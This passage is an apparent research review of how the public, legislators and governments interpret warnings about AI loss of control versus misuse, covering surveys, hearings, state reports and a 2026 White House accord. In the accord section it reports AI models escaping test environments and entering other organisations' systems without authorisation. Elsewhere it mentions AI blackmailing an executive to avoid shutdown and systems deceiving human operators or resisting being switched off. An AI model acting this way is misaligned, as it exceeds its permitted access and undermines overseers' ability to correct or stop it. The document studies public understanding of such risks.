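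Participants answered questions before and after reading. For one set of questions, they read short stories about harm involving AI and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible. In one story, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong answer about allergies, and the customer has a life-threatening reaction.

Participants also rated how far they agreed with statements about losing control, such as that people may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. The instructions told them to consider "the behavior of the AI system alone" and not the intentions of its developers or operators. This is therefore one of the few outcomes in these studies that separates loss of control from misuse.

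Human-like language made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues reported Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, and treated anything above three as moderate evidence. For loss of control, the data were about seven times as likely if human-like language had no effect as if it had one. The figure for the responsibility of the AI system was about the same. The evidence favoured no effect for 12 of their 13 outcomes and was inconclusive for the other. For language models alone, however, the loss-of-control result was also inconclusive, so human-like language may still have some effect there.

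The researchers also tested whether people pick up human-like language from what they read. Before and after the articles, participants looked at a picture of a conversation between a person and a chatbot and described it in a few sentences. An AI model counted the human-like phrases, and the researchers checked 100 descriptions by hand. Among people who had read about language models, the data strongly favoured no difference between those given the human-like version and those given the plain one. Among people who had read about recommendation systems, the result was inconclusive.

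A single session of reading can still change minds. A fifth group, of 97 people, read the "Doomsday" packet, the researchers' name for excerpts from three published articles about the dangers of AI. Afterwards they rated AI as worse for society than before, by 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and the evidence for that change was overwhelming. They also had less faith in safety testing, and their descriptions of the chatbot contained more human-like phrases. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this last result strong, but its Bayes factor of 2.7 is below their own threshold for even moderate evidence.

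The packet's effect on fear of losing control is harder to judge because the researchers used different statements before and after. The earlier statements were fairly mild, such as the claim that AI can influence people's opinions, while the later ones included the claim about not being able to turn AI off. Agreement fell in every group, presumably because the later statements were harder to accept.

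| What participants read | Average agreement before | Average agreement after |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 3.17 | 2.88 |
| Language models, plain wording | 3.23 | 2.81 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 3.19 | 2.44 |
| Recommendation systems, plain wording | 3.18 | 2.49 |
| "Doomsday" packet | 3.21 | 3.07 |

Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers and found the result inconclusive. Comparing them with the other groups is more informative, because all five groups answered the same statements and started at about the same level. The Doomsday readers ended up 0.2 to 0.6 points higher than the other groups. The researchers report no test of that gap, but it suggests that the packet made people more inclined to believe that AI could escape human control. People who had read about language models, which nobody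 fully understands, also ended up more worried about control than people who had read about recommendation systems, whichever wording they saw.

The Doomsday packet mixed several dangers, so it is unclear what its readers thought they had been warned about. The packet covered AI systems that seek power or blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It also compared AI to nuclear weapons, told the story of a Soviet submarine that nearly fired a nuclear torpedo, and quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton on the difficulty of stopping "bad actors". A reader could have finished it more afraid of runaway machines, of terrorists, or of both.

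In every group, both before and after reading, participants on average held the user most responsible and the AI system least. Reading the Doomsday packet barely changed how much responsibility they assigned to users and developers. This is only weak evidence that people look for a human culprit first, because most of the stories featured a user who relied on AI without checking it. Someone can reasonably blame that user and still expect a future AI to act against everyone's wishes.

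### Persuading people and being understood

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a talk Soares gave at Harvard in March. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with Kestin for about 35, and then took questions.

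Eighty-nine people answered the survey both before and after. It asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity, if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most people gave the same answer both times, but of the 35 who changed it, 29 raised it. The share who strongly agreed with the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement rose from 73 to 85 per cent.

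Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. The talk could have corrected newcomers who thought the danger was terrorists, or newcomers could have already understood the warning but not heard the arguments for it. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't ask who or what would cause the catastrophe. Even the main question didn't single out loss of control, since a dictator with obedient AI could also deprive most of humanity of power for good.

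The size of the change is uncertain too. There was no control group, so some of the rise could have come from answering the same question twice, or from a wish to agree with a speaker who was still in the room. The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book with an alarming title, and 93 per cent agreed with the extinction statement before the talk began, compared with 70 per cent in a 2023 national poll. Of the 129 people who filled in the first survey, 40 have no matching second one. If people who were unimpressed were more likely to leave early, the remaining answers would overstate how persuasive the talk was.

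In October 2025, for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans to learn what would get people to act. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which hopes to mobilise the public on AI risk. The messages covered six themes, with three messages on each: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

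The survey used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four of the messages, chosen at random. Thinking of actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative, the respondent picked the most and least compelling of the four. On average, each person saw each message three or four times. A message scored well if people often chose it as the best and seldom as the worst, and about zero if they chose it equally often as best and worst.

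Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Those about existential risk came last overall. They were worst or second worst in most groups, but fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24, so the results are less uniform than the paper's abstract suggests when it puts existential risk last "across all demographics". Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should start with jobs and children.

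These scores only compare the 18 messages with one another, so they don't show whether any message would move people to sign a petition. The scores also depend on what people said would move them, since nobody had to sign anything.

Above all, the scores measure how persuasive a message is, not how well people understood it. An accountant might understand the warning that an AI could escape its makers' control and destroy humanity, but still say that a message about layoffs would be more likely to make her write to her representative. Another respondent might think the extinction message is about terrorists and find it compelling. The accountant would lower the extinction message's score and the other respondent would raise it, even though only the accountant understood it.

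Respondents in the test probably distinguished extinction warnings from warnings about weapons, at least when a question put the two side by side. The weapons theme scored higher, whereas the two should have scored about the same if people generally heard extinction warnings as warnings about weapons. This evidence is weak, because the wording differed as well as the theme, and seeing the two together may have made the difference clearer than it would be in conversation.

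Even people who study this subject use "loss of control" in more than one sense. Trippenbach and colleagues report that, in separate focus groups, some people who worried about AI's role in the economy placed it within "a wider narrative of loss of control". These participants talked about exploited workers and rich technologists chasing money, which is close to what the phrase meant in the canvassers' discussion.

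### Asking people what they heard

No published experiment seems to have asked people to restate a warning about AI catastrophe, or to say who or what would cause the harm, though a few studies have come close.

Hou and colleagues gave their participants a nine-question reading quiz and dropped anyone who got fewer than seven right. They kept 97 of the 100 people who read the Doomsday packet. Four of the questions concerned AI systems that misbehaved or might do so, including one on what "goal drift" means and one on how an AI might seek power. Anyone who passed had to get at least two of those four right. So when people read several pages that describe a rogue AI in detail, nearly all seem to take in at least some of it.

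That counts against the strongest reading of Byrnes's remark that newcomers miss the point 25 times. But the quiz was multiple-choice, and the wrong answers were easy to spot. One wrong answer to the question about seeking power was that the AI might make art and write essays. The quiz also tested memory of a text, whereas Byrnes was describing what people take a speaker to mean. A person can correctly report what an article says about rogue AI and still believe that terrorism is what really worries sensible experts.

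Other studies have used open-ended questions or looked for misunderstandings, but about different things. Rethink Priorities asked people why they disagreed with the extinction statement and coded their answers, but didn't ask what they took the statement to mean. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) reports a survey of 960 Americans, meant partly to find out where they misunderstand the technology's limits, but the survey concerns failures in everyday use rather than catastrophe.

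The closest model for a proper test is a pilot survey in FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). Researchers asked 250 people to define AI in their own words and to rate nine statements about it, including one that AI can develop a consciousness. After some distracting questions, each person read one of five short definitions of AI, chosen at random. One described AI simply as a computer process that finds patterns in a great deal of data. Participants then said whether and how their understanding had changed, and rated the nine statements again.

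The researchers sorted the first set of definitions into themes. Some people said AI mimics human intelligence, some that humans create it, and some that it is a form of computation. Others described a sentient, autonomous being. After reading a definition, 21 per cent said their understanding had changed. The two most effective definitions made people more likely to think of AI as detecting patterns and less likely to think of it as conscious.

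The pilot had no control group, because everyone read a definition, so some of the improvement may have come from rating the same statements twice. It also tested how people understand AI, not how they understand warnings about it. But it shows that researchers can collect people's own accounts of AI, sort them, and see whether a single sentence changes them. A study of warnings would need to do the same with people's accounts of what a warning means.

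### A test for reinterpretation

An experiment on reinterpretation could randomly give each participant one of three short warnings.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Explicit | An AI system could become so capable that its makers can't correct it or switch it off. It could then kill everyone, although nobody wanted that. The world should take this very seriously. |
| Nuclear comparison | The same, except that the last sentence says the world should take this as seriously as nuclear war. |
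| Accident | The same as the explicit version, except that "by accident" replaces "although nobody wanted that". |

Each altered version differs from the explicit one in a single phrase, so any difference in how people understand the two must come from that phrase or from chance. Comparing the nuclear version with the explicit one would test the view that speakers themselves cause listeners to hear a warning about weapons. The accident version would test Byrnes's hope that the word "accident" prevents confusion.

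Participants would first explain in their own words what the speaker was warning about, and then say who or what would cause the harm. The last question would be whether anyone in the warning wanted the harm to happen, because asking it earlier would suggest to participants that perhaps nobody did.

Belief and priority need their own questions. Participants would estimate how likely the speaker's scenario was, and separately rate the urgency of loss of control and of misuse. Asking what worries them most about AI would also help, because someone keen to talk about terrorists could do so there and would be less likely to bring them up when asked what the speaker meant.

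Two coders would sort the written answers without knowing which version each person had read. Participants would often repeat words from their version, such as "nuclear" and "accident", so the researchers would have to blank these out first. The coders would separate answers that name a person who wants the harm from answers that name an AI its makers can't control. Answers that blame careless developers would go in the second group. Answers about an ordinary malfunction and vague answers would each need their own category. If the coders often disagreed, the results would mean little.

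Hou and colleagues dropped participants who failed a reading quiz, which made sense in a study of how wording affects opinion. Researchers studying misunderstanding should keep those participants, because they are the people the researchers want to find.

If many people who had read the explicit version still named a human villain, Byrnes would have strong support, since the text had told them that nobody wanted the harm. If villains were common only in responses to the nuclear comparison, the speaker's wording would more likely be the cause. If people restated all three versions accurately, their answers on belief and urgency would distinguish re-ranking from rejection. The experiment would probably find some of each and show how common each was.

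It could also test whether listeners reinterpret a warning because they think well of the speaker. Half of each group would learn that the warning came from a senior AI engineer, and the other half that it came from an anonymous post online. If respect for the speaker causes the reinterpretation, the engineer's warning should produce more human villains than the anonymous one, even though the words are identical.

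### How many people the test would need

Suppose that 30 per cent of people misread one version and 20 per cent misread another. These rates are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. By convention, researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (its "power") and accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is none. Those two choices correspond to the numbers 0.84 and 1.96 in the standard formula for the size of each group:

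n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

The middle part measures how much answers vary from person to person, and the last part is the square of the difference the researchers hope to detect. Three groups would therefore need about 870 people. That number rises quickly under less convenient assumptions.

| Assumption | People per group |
|---|---|
| 30% misread one version and 20% the other | 290 |
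| The same, with a stricter threshold because the researchers compare all three pairs of versions | 390 |
| The same as the first row, but coders put one answer in ten on the wrong side | 510 |
| 30% misread one version and 25% the other | 1,250 |

Coding errors make the groups look more alike. If coders misclassify one in ten answers of each kind, true rates of 30 and 20 per cent will appear as 34 and 26 per cent, and the ten-point difference shrinks to eight. Halving the true difference increases the required sample size even more, since the formula squares the difference.

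An experiment of this size is clearly feasible. Hoes and Gilardi's June 2024 experiment had about 1,200 people in each group, if the groups were equal. They could have asked the people who read the catastrophe headlines who or what would cause the harm. If about 30 per cent had named a human villain, they could have estimated that share to within three percentage points.

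## How legislators and governments have understood the warnings

Legislators often respond to warnings about AI in public hearings, and the transcripts show how they understood the warnings. In one transcript from 2023, a US senator apparently took a warning about another danger to be about unemployment, rather than about a form of misuse such as terrorism.

### A senator asks about jobs

On 16 May 2023 a Senate subcommittee heard from Sam Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said in his opening remarks that perhaps his biggest nightmare was a new industrial revolution that would displace millions of workers (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*, rush transcript).

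He returned to jobs when he questioned Altman. He quoted Altman calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Then he added, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which he called his own biggest long-term nightmare. He asked what Altman's biggest nightmare was and whether Altman shared his concern.

Altman could easily have corrected Blumenthal, but instead said that he expected AI to have a significant effect on jobs and that the jobs of the future would be far better. He also urged the senators to think of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, as "a tool, not a creature", and said people had a great deal of control over it. That may have been a fair description of GPT-4, but the statement Blumenthal quoted was about superhuman machines.

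Montgomery and Marcus also talked about jobs, but Marcus then said he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear, and pointed out that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. Altman said his worst fear was that the AI industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He said this could happen "in a lot of different ways" but didn't describe any of them.

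Blumenthal's remark is close to a clear example of reinterpretation, because losing jobs does not threaten humanity's existence. Still, he was guessing at what Altman "may have had in mind", and he followed the guess with a question. He may also have used the quotation to introduce a subject he already planned to raise, since each senator had only seven minutes. He called jobs his own biggest nightmare, but he could have ranked them first while fully understanding Altman.

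The exchange is better evidence about Altman than about his listeners. He had two chances to say that he feared machines nobody could control. The second came after another witness told the senators that they still hadn't heard Altman's worst fear. If Blumenthal left thinking the warning was about jobs, Altman was partly responsible.

In the same hearing, Blumenthal changed a metaphor in the way the misunderstanding view would predict. Marcus had compared AI systems to bulls in a china shop, "powerful, reckless, and difficult to control". Blumenthal replied that some people might call it "more like a bomb in a China shop, not a bull". Somebody has to build a bomb, whereas a bull breaks the china without anyone wanting it to. The quip is weak evidence, though, because Blumenthal went straight on to chatbots that give wrong answers about drug interactions, which is an accident risk.

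Later, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use AI, "intentionally or unintentionally", to kill everyone. His question covered misuse and accidents, but in both cases he imagined people using the AI. Altman's answer was more specific this time, and included a proposal to test models before release to see whether they could copy themselves and escape "into the wild". So the senators did hear about loss of control that day, but Altman raised it as an example of a safety test, not as the thing he feared.

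### Do legislators prefer stories about weapons?

The hearing was the first of six that the subcommittee held on the oversight of AI in 2023 and 2024. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed all six, which included 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, and sorted statements by the view of AI they expressed. Industry witnesses often put forward three views that senators then took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies are building it in keeping with American values.

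Leach did not sort statements by type of danger, so the analysis can't show whether senators confused loss of control with misuse. But it does suggest that warnings about loss of control might get little response because people who think nobody can stop AI have little reason to consider slowing it down. At the second hearing, Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared AI development to a gold rush with few law enforcers to prevent crimes. He doubted there would be a pause even though he thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away.

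When people see AI as a national project, they ask which country has it. Senator Chris Coons was concerned that China wanted its AI to reinforce the values of the Chinese Communist Party. His concern was about AI that does what a government wants, whereas losing control of AI would be a problem for any government.

Leach is mainly concerned about harm AI already does, such as scams and environmental damage, and is sometimes harsh on the participants. Leach writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal was willing to consider regulation that would slow development or limit the companies' power, but Altman had suggested in his opening statement that the government might require licences to develop and release the most capable models.

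State legislatures and governors have also set up committees to study AI. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found such committees in 31 states, 18 of which had published reports. They recorded every risk each report mentioned, however briefly, and compared the results with the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks drawn from 65 research documents.

| Risk | Share of research documents | Share of state reports |
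|---|---|---|
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 51% | 50% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 40% | 44% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones | 48% | 0% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 25% | 11% |
| AI that is not capable or reliable enough | 56% | 22% |
| AI that works less well for some groups | 17% | 50% |

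Migineishvili and colleagues write that 13 per cent of state reports mention cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, but give the figure as 16 per cent in their table. The table is probably right, because three reports out of 18 is just under 17 per cent and no whole number of reports out of 18 gives 13 per cent.

State committees mentioned fraud and disinformation about as often as researchers did, but wrote much less about catastrophes involving either weapons or AI with its own goals. Weapons appeared in only about three of the 18 reports, though they should appear often if state officials generally heard warnings about runaway AI as warnings about weapons. AI with its own goals appeared in none, but chance could easily produce that difference with so few reports.

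The committees' mandates explain much of this. Wisconsin's task force was about the workforce, Oklahoma's report was a strategy for state agencies, and South Dakota's committee studied AI together with children's access to the internet. Members of such committees could understand loss of control and still leave it out because it fell outside their mandate. Migineishvili and colleagues also acknowledge that the comparison favours the researchers, because the repository's documents were written to classify AI risks.

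When a committee's report leaves out a risk, lawmakers in the same state may still address it later. California's 2023 report was one of the 18 that did not mention AI pursuing its own goals, but two years later the state's lawmakers passed Senate Bill 53, which explicitly covers loss of control.

### Officials who describe loss of control accurately

Some governments have distinguished misuse from loss of control in writing. The 2023 Bletchley Declaration, whose 29 signatories include the United States and China, attributes the risks of the most advanced AI to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

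Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, quote the declaration along with statements by officials and experts from both countries. They looked for statements that took extreme risks seriously and did not try to be comprehensive. Their collection therefore shows that some officials understand loss of control, but not how many.

In 2024 TC260, the Chinese committee that writes national cybersecurity standards, issued a standard telling companies to be cautious with any AI able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. These abilities would be dangerous even if no user meant any harm. The same standard lists AI-generated content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system as a main security risk. "AI security" in a Chinese document may therefore refer to political speech as well as to loss of control of AI.

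The clearest description of loss of control that Wasil and Durgin quote from the United States came from a Senate witness, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He said in 2023 that an AI might receive a goal that implied keeping itself running, exploit a loophole in that goal and escape human control. He was speaking at the second of the hearings that Leach studied, to the same subcommittee whose members had discussed Altman's warning in terms of jobs earlier that year.

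Elected officials were often less specific about what might cause a catastrophe. Representative Don Beyer said that Congress shouldn't ignore "the end of humanity", even if the chance was only one in 1,000. Senators Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young wanted committees to establish how likely artificial general intelligence was and how large its risks would be. All five took catastrophe seriously, but neither statement shows whether they had in mind one caused by a person or by a machine.

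The Framework for Mitigating Extreme AI Risks, which Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King published in 2024, is the likeliest example of legislators understanding the warnings as being about weapons. In the passage that Wasil and Durgin quote, the senators warn that "foreign adversaries, terrorists, and less sophisticated bad actors" could misuse powerful AI, and that AI could help develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. The passage does not mention AI that acts against its makers' wishes.

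The four senators may have thought that "extreme risk" meant misuse. Or they may have known about loss of control but focused on weapons because Congress already had laws and agencies for dealing with them, or because they considered weapons more urgent. A bill or framework records what its sponsors agreed to act on, which can be much less than what they understand.

Officials can also raise loss of control when the subject is a rival state. At a House hearing in June 2025 on competition with China over AI, Representative Jill Tokuda of Hawaii asked whether any country, including the United States, could lose control of an advanced system and leave the world to deal with an independent AI. Her question is a useful counterexample because, given the hearing's topic, she could easily have spoken only about China.

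No published survey of legislators or their staff seems to separate loss of control from misuse. Staff would be especially useful to survey because they often write the questions legislators read out at hearings. A researcher could show them a short warning and ask what the speaker feared, then ask separately which AI dangers they thought their committee had the power to address. The second question would help the researcher tell whether a focus on misuse came from misunderstanding the warning or from the limits of the committee's mandate.

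### From AI safety to AI security in Britain

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It added that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

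In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping advanced AI systems acting as people intend. Britain was still worried about AI escaping control, though the announcement alone might suggest otherwise, and the institute's staff clearly understood that this risk was different from terrorism.

Politics probably explains the new name better. Three days before the announcement, US Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. British ministers may have wanted a word the US government would like better. They may also have wanted to distance the institute from arguments about biased or censored chatbots, which some people also called "AI safety". These motives are guesses based on the timing and the announcement.

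"Security" can include loss of control, as in Google DeepMind's plan to treat its own AI as an untrusted insider. But most people associate the word with attackers, so a warning from an institute with "security" in its name is more likely to make them think of hackers and terrorists. The change of name could therefore lead the public to misunderstand the institute's warnings, even though it didn't reflect any misunderstanding within the institute.

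### The White House Accord

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that was mostly about cybersecurity. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order told agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of military and civilian government systems. Such defences are useful against both criminals and an uncontrolled AI, so the order doesn't show which threat the administration had in mind.

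Three months later, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence went further. Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September, soon after the heads of several AI companies had called for a slower pace. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of its wording. Each company agreed to set up four layers of control:

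1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models don't hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks the same things from outside.
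4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the teams and auditors.

The three named areas, cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, are familiar from warnings about misuse. But the companies also promised to monitor alignment during training, before any customer could misuse the model. The clause on unintended access is about accidents, since it covers things that nobody at the company wanted a model to do.

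*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects that clause to incidents that three of the companies had disclosed. In four cases, Anthropic's Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also reported models that reached beyond their tests. Officials who might have dismissed a prediction about runaway AI now had recent examples, and the problem described in the Accord closely resembles those incidents.

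The Accord has nothing comparable on catastrophe. None of its four layers requires a company to show that it could stop a model that resisted, or to slow down if it couldn't. A company could follow all four and still train a much more capable model as fast as it liked.

Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain that gap, because Dario Amodei, who had argued in detail for slowing down, was in the room and signed the document. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump praised the companies' self-policing and compared the document to a constitution. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the Accord only "a start". The administration had heard the request to slow down and rejected it. It may still have accepted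 the warning, since someone can believe that AI might escape control and also think that slowing American companies would make matters worse.

The Accord is also voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although its signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Six competing companies and a president opposed to new rules were unlikely to agree on a text that forced any of the companies to stop.

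According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company has since agreed to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later. No date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

Those standards should show more about the administration's priorities than the Accord did. "Technical safety controls" could mean filters that block customers' requests for help with a nerve agent, or barriers that keep a model inside its test environment. The companies agreed on the dates with a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Because intelligence chiefs usually focus on foreign adversaries, people might expect the filters to come first.

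On the day of the Accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that the term, used this way, refers broadly to AI. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. When a researcher tells a federal official that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, the official may now think the researcher means something like the chatbot on a government website, and reasonably conclude that the researcher is exaggerating.

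### What Trump and Xi agreed to control

At a summit in late September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said they had also agreed on the term "super intelligence", CBS reported.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and publicly took different positions on AI. Xi wanted Washington and Beijing to work together on AI's security risks and to keep the technology "under human control", as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the same disagreement.

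Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed on a narrower point, that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

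There is no official text to check this against. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Bessent's words also leave unclear what counts as a "major" action and whether an officer who has ten seconds to approve a strike is "involved" in the decision.

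The agreement limits what commanders may delegate to a machine, which could prevent a war that starts because of a software error. Although it sounds like a response to warnings about loss of control, it would do nothing about a company that loses control of a model during training. Even on the battlefield, an officer could approve every strike and still not be in control if the system that recommended the targets had deceived her.

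This does not show that either leader thinks loss of control is about weapons. Governments control their own armed forces, so they can make promises about them without passing a law or regulating a company. The idea was also familiar, since President Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump opposed global rules and Xi favoured coordination, but both could accept a principle about armies that needed no inspectors.

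Xi's own phrase, "human control", is closer to the researchers' worry because he applied it to AI as a whole. It is also vague enough for almost anyone to support, as about 8 in 10 Americans do. A ruling party could even take it to mean that the party decides what an AI may say.

Scientists from the two countries had already been more precise. Wasil and Durgin record that in 2023 a group including Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University called for "clear red lines" that, if crossed, would require the immediate shutdown of an AI system and all its copies. The group wanted governments to preserve the ability to carry out such a shutdown, and developers to show regulators, even during training, that their most advanced systems would not cross the lines. This requirement on developers would apply even to a system that no army or criminal had ever used.

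## Ways of explaining accident risk and what each one distorts

Even a persuasive explanation of accident risk distorts the risk if it leaves people with false beliefs about who or what would cause the harm, whether anyone would intend it, how likely it is, or what would prevent it. Misunderstanding the cause tends to lead people to the wrong remedy. *Evaluating the Application of the Mental Model Mapping Tool (M-Tool)* describes a study in which people's beliefs about the cause of climate change predicted which policies they preferred.

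Likelihood is the hardest part of this standard to apply because informed people disagree about it. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 per cent and the average was 16.2 per cent. Nobody can check whether a listener's estimate is correct, but after a fair explanation the listener should know what the speaker believes and that other experts disagree.

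Every short explanation leaves something out, which distorts the message when listeners fill the gap with something false. For example, someone might hear "extinction from AI" and imagine a terrorist using AI to cause it.

### Calling it an accident

*Proposal*, posted on the forum LessWrong on or before 16 May 2023, recommends calling loss of control a type of "accident risk". Speakers would keep the term "existential risk" and add "accident" when a listener might be thinking of misuse.

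The post presents its argument as an invented conversation. Alice hears that Bob worries about existential risk from AI and assumes he means misuse. He says the AI would kill everyone on its own, and she asks for a comparison. He suggests nuclear explosions, so she guesses misuse again. He mentions the old fear that a nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere on fire, but she has never heard of it. He tries "instrumental convergence", and she guesses misuse a third time. When he says that the creators didn't intend the result, she drops misuse but has nothing to compare the danger with. She puts her chance of looking into his arguments at about 10 per cent.

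The conversation goes better when Bob says "accident risk" at the start. Alice thinks of car crashes and industrial accidents and asks whether AI needs more laboratory testing. Bob explains that the damage could spread far beyond the laboratory, and her chance of looking further rises to about 30 per cent. Both percentages are made up, so they aren't evidence that the term works. Even in the dialogue, a plain sentence about what the creators intended is enough to end the talk of misuse, though the word "accident" ends it sooner and gives Alice a familiar comparison.

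*Proposal* likens advanced AI to heavy machinery. The comparison points to a sensible remedy, which is to require more protection than an expert's brilliant safety plan or the maker's good intentions, as society already does for such machinery. Someone thinking of a factory press is also unlikely to imagine that the machine hates people.

Comparing the danger to an industrial accident leaves out that an AI system might resist being shut down, which a factory press can't do. Most accidents are over by the time investigators arrive, but a system that had escaped control might keep working against the people trying to stop it. One commenter under the post thought the danger sounded more like war, because "the agency of our enemy" made it frightening. A listener who hears only "accident" may picture the overloaded power line rather than the system that locked out its engineers. They would ask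 for more testing, which is useful, but might not see why a system could behave well in the tests and differently afterwards.

Another commenter objected that "accident" implies AI is safe unless something goes wrong, whereas they believed AI does unwanted things by default. They still thought the word was the best way for most people to grasp the risk. That seems reasonable, because someone who pictures a malfunction is closer to the truth than someone who pictures a terrorist, and the speaker can then explain what the word leaves out.

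### Does "accident" excuse the company?

Krueger had objected to the word "accident" months earlier, in the post where Byrnes left his comment about the confusion. He argued that the word makes a catastrophe sound unpredictable, when he expects it to come from an obvious risk that people failed to take seriously. He also thought it absolved the people who built the system. "They should have known better," he wrote, and good intentions were no excuse. He objected most to sorting every risk into either accident or misuse.

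Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, replied that when a company's product fails, calling it an "accident" prompts people to ask why the company didn't deal with the problem. People still blame Boeing for the two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, even when they call them accidents. Byrnes gave the example of a driver who shuts his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and accidentally drives into an IKEA. Krueger called Shah's point a good one but still thought that people who say "accident" often go on as if nobody could have foreseen the result, and he suggested "unintentional" instead.

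A survey can help settle disagreements about what the word "accident" means to people. Girasek's *How members of the public interpret the word accident* reports a 1996 telephone survey of 943 American adults. When they heard the word, 94 per cent usually thought that nobody had caused the event on purpose, and 83 per cent that somebody could have prevented it. Only 26 per cent thought that fate controlled it, but 71 per cent thought that nobody could have predicted it.

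Krueger was therefore right that accidents sound unpredictable, but most people don't take "unpredictable" to mean "unavoidable". Girasek suggests they are thinking of individual cases, where even experts can't say who will get hurt. This is fairly accurate for AI too, since researchers can't say which system will escape control, if any does, but they can recommend precautions.

The survey researchers didn't ask about blame, and they told people to think of car crashes, falls, fires and poisonings rather than new technology. They also reached only 35 per cent of the households they knew to be eligible. But later research had a similar result. *Does Scientific Evidence Support a Ban on Using the Word "Accident"?* (Girasek, 2023) reviewed eleven studies from seven countries and found that most people in them thought accidents were preventable. Two of the studies replaced "accident" with "injury",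 which made no difference to that belief.

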